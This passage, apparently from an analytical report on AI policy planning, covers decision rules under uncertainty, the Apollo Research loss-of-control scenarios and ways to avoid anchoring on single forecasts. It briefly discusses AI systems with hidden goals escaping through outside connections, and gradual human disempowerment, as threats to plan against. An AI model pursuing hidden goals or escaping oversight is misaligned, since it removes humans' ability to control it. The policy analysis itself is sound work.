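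The conditions under which Measure A does worse than Measure B can be found by hand. Suppose the official doesn't know how much of the risk A prevents will reappear elsewhere, or how dangerous the other paths are. If nothing reappears, A is better than B as long as the other paths carry less than about 6.7 points of risk. If 40 percent or more reappears, A reduces total risk by at most 3 points, and B reduces it by at least that much on the testing path alone. So A does worse than B when much of the risk moves elsewhere or when the other paths are dangerous.

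The official could then revise A by requiring companies to guard their models closely during the tests. If only a tenth of the prevented risk now reappears, A saves 4.5 points and is better than B if the other paths carry less than 5. In the original example they carry 10, so the official should still choose B, but anyone who disagrees can say which number they would change.

The analyst also needs a rule for comparing results across futures without probabilities. The max-min rule chooses the measure with the best worst case. The min-max regret rule looks at how far each measure falls short of the best choice in each future, and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. They can disagree, as with these invented scores:

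| | AI becomes dangerous | AI stalls |
|---|---|---|
| Halt development | 4 | 3 |
| Test and monitor | 2 | 9 |

Max-min selects the halt, because its worst score is 3 and the worst score for testing and monitoring is 2. Min-max regret selects testing and monitoring, because it never falls short by more than 2 points, while the halt falls short by 6 if AI stalls. The climate review warns that max-min is often too conservative. Here, choosing the halt gives up 6 points if AI stalls to gain 2 in the other future. That could still be right if the 2 points represent the survival of humanity, so the official has to decide what the scores mean before relying on either rule.

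Researchers seem to have recommended robust decision-making for AI but not yet applied it to an AI policy. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) suggests that governments write a broad set of AI scenarios and list the capabilities they would need in each, as the US Federal Emergency Management Agency does for other disasters. No government will be able to afford every capability on the list, so the paper recommends choosing those that are valuable in many futures or that protect against the worst ones at low cost. It names robust decision-making as a suitable method for this choice. It warns that governments may otherwise react to whichever risk is most prominent at the time.

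A full application would need a model that calculates how well a measure works in each future. Climate economists have such models. Iverson (2012), for example, used the regret rule to examine climate policy under uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds to emissions. Nobody has a comparable model of how Beijing would react to a broken treaty. As a rougher version, researchers could play the same policy through many tabletop exercises with different starting conditions and look for what the failures had in common.

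### Twelve scenarios and three degrees

Using several scenarios can also help people agree on what they are trying to prevent. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, published by Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. They found that official reports and bills define loss of control very differently, and that only some of the definitions require that humans have no clear way to regain control.

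They took twelve concrete scenarios from the literature and placed each on two scales. Severity covers how many people the event affects and how badly, and persistence covers how hard it is to stop. They used economic impact as a stand-in for these, on scales that run from 0 to 100 and have no natural units. They then distinguished three degrees:

- A deviation causes some harm but stays below the economic threshold that US agencies use for national-level events.
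- Bounded loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
- Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

An official who has these categories can ask how many people an incident affected and how hard it was to stop, rather than having to ask whether it looks like the beginning of AI 2027. This could prevent false alarms over minor incidents and help officials notice a serious one that doesn't resemble any famous story.

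Stix and colleagues recommend measures that don't depend on which scenario occurs, such as giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task. They don't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is. They argue that an AI with enough access could cause a disaster through an ordinary malfunction as well as through misalignment. Because both routes depend on access, a successor model in the testing path would have a harder time escaping if it had no connection to outside computers, whether its flaw was a hidden goal or a programming error.

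The twelve scenarios cover only what earlier writers had imagined, and not all of that. Stix and colleagues left out human disempowerment because it was too uncertain to place on their scales. Their categories therefore don't cover the gradual loss of influence in Christiano's slow story or in the handover path. A regulator who relied only on those categories could miss a danger that never produces an incident.

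### Cheaper habits

CFG's project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, and few officials can spend eight months on scenarios before making a decision. There are quicker ways to avoid anchoring on a single story, but the evidence for most of them is indirect, because researchers don't seem to have tested them on people reading about AI.

One way to limit anchoring is to write the opposite story first. Before reading AI 2027, an official could spend half an hour writing a page in which AI stalls, or in which it advances quickly and nothing terrible happens. Carroll's students found the election result they had imagined more likely, and imagining two outcomes would plausibly weaken this effect for each. The order matters because people who have already read a detailed forecast may write an opposite that only reverses its ending. One drawback is the contrast effect, in which reading opposite scenarios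 can make each seem more extreme. The official should therefore use the page as a reminder that another future is possible, not as a forecast of it.

Writers can also label each step with its probability given the earlier ones, and print the product at the end so that readers don't overlook it. Counts may work better than percentages, as they did in Tversky and Kahneman's heart-attack problem. A label could read, "Of the 80 futures in which this happens, 64 continue to the next step." CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future seriously, and labels may make them less likely to do so.

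A reader can also write down, in advance, which observations would make them drop the story. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers for reassessing plans. For example, planners who expect general AI to take a long time should think again if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. (AI models drafted most of the report's text, with human researchers directing and checking them.)

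Both of these triggers would lead people to expect AI sooner. Someone who has anchored on AI 2027 needs triggers that would lead them to expect it later, such as METR's time horizon taking more than a year to double, or no superhuman programmer by the end of 2028. A trigger is useful only if it is much more likely in one story than in the others. The arrival of good programming agents would have failed this test. Writing the trigger down beforehand also stops people from changing the measure after they see the result.

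The last habit is to have someone else write the rival story. CFG's own work gives a little evidence that this helps. Its team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict between the United States and China. Outside experts who read the draft suggested that the two might instead settle into a long standoff, which nobody on the team had thought of, so CFG wrote a separate ending for each. The contest for alternatives to AI 2027 is less encouraging, since its organisers thought most of the entries were poor. A government that wants a good rival story will probably have to pay somebody to spend months on it.

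### Sets with the same blind spot

Scenarios can differ in many ways and still share an assumption. If every scenario assumes that American companies stay ahead, and there is a 20 percent chance that they won't, adding ten more with the same assumption leaves that 20 percent uncovered. A larger set may even be worse, because readers will feel that they have considered everything.

The same people often contribute to several sets of AI scenarios. CFG drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 story for ideas and on AI 2027 for its upper limits on computing power. It also consulted Kokotajlo, Lifland and Davidson, among other experts. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo for feedback too. This overlap isn't improper, since few people know the subject well. But an official who finds similar assumptions in AI 2027, CFG's scenarios and the RAND report shouldn't count them as three independent confirmations.

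The best remedy is to list the assumptions all the scenarios share and write a scenario that breaks one of them. For instance, even the slowest scenario in CFG's set starts with the largest training run growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. CFG considered a global economic crisis as a parameter but didn't make it one of the nine. Someone could add a scenario in which investors lose confidence and companies cancel their largest data centres. That scenario would show which safety measures depend on the companies having money to pay for them.

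### Favourites, middles and inflated totals

Readers can also anchor on one scenario in a set, as the managers at UPS seem to have done with "Brave New World". When scenarios form a scale from mild to severe, readers may take the middle one as the forecast. Kilian and colleagues encourage this by calling "Accelerating Change" one of the more plausible and "middle-of-the-road" futures. A grid of nine scenarios also has an obvious centre, which is general AI in twenty years with safety of intermediate difficulty.

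An even number of scenarios leaves no middle one, but readers can still choose a favourite. It may be better to give different scenarios to different officials. In the transport workshops, experts changed their advice to suit the scenario they had worked with. If one official works through the testing path, another the theft path and another the handover path, each may favour the measures that suit that path, but they won't all lean the same way, and their disagreements will show which measures depend on one story.

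Considering more scenarios can also inflate the total probability. The probabilities Tetlock's experts gave added up to 158 percent after they considered detailed branches. An official can guard against this by estimating the total risk of catastrophe first, then dividing it among the paths. With a total of 20 points, they might give 8 to testing, 5 to theft, 3 to handover and 4 to "something else".

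If a colleague then describes a new path that deserves 3 points, the official should normally take those points from "something else" and keep the total at 20. The official should raise the total only if the new path shows that they had underestimated the unknown dangers, and should say so. Keeping "something else" on the list also makes it harder to forget that the list is incomplete, because the remaining point covers paths that nobody has described.
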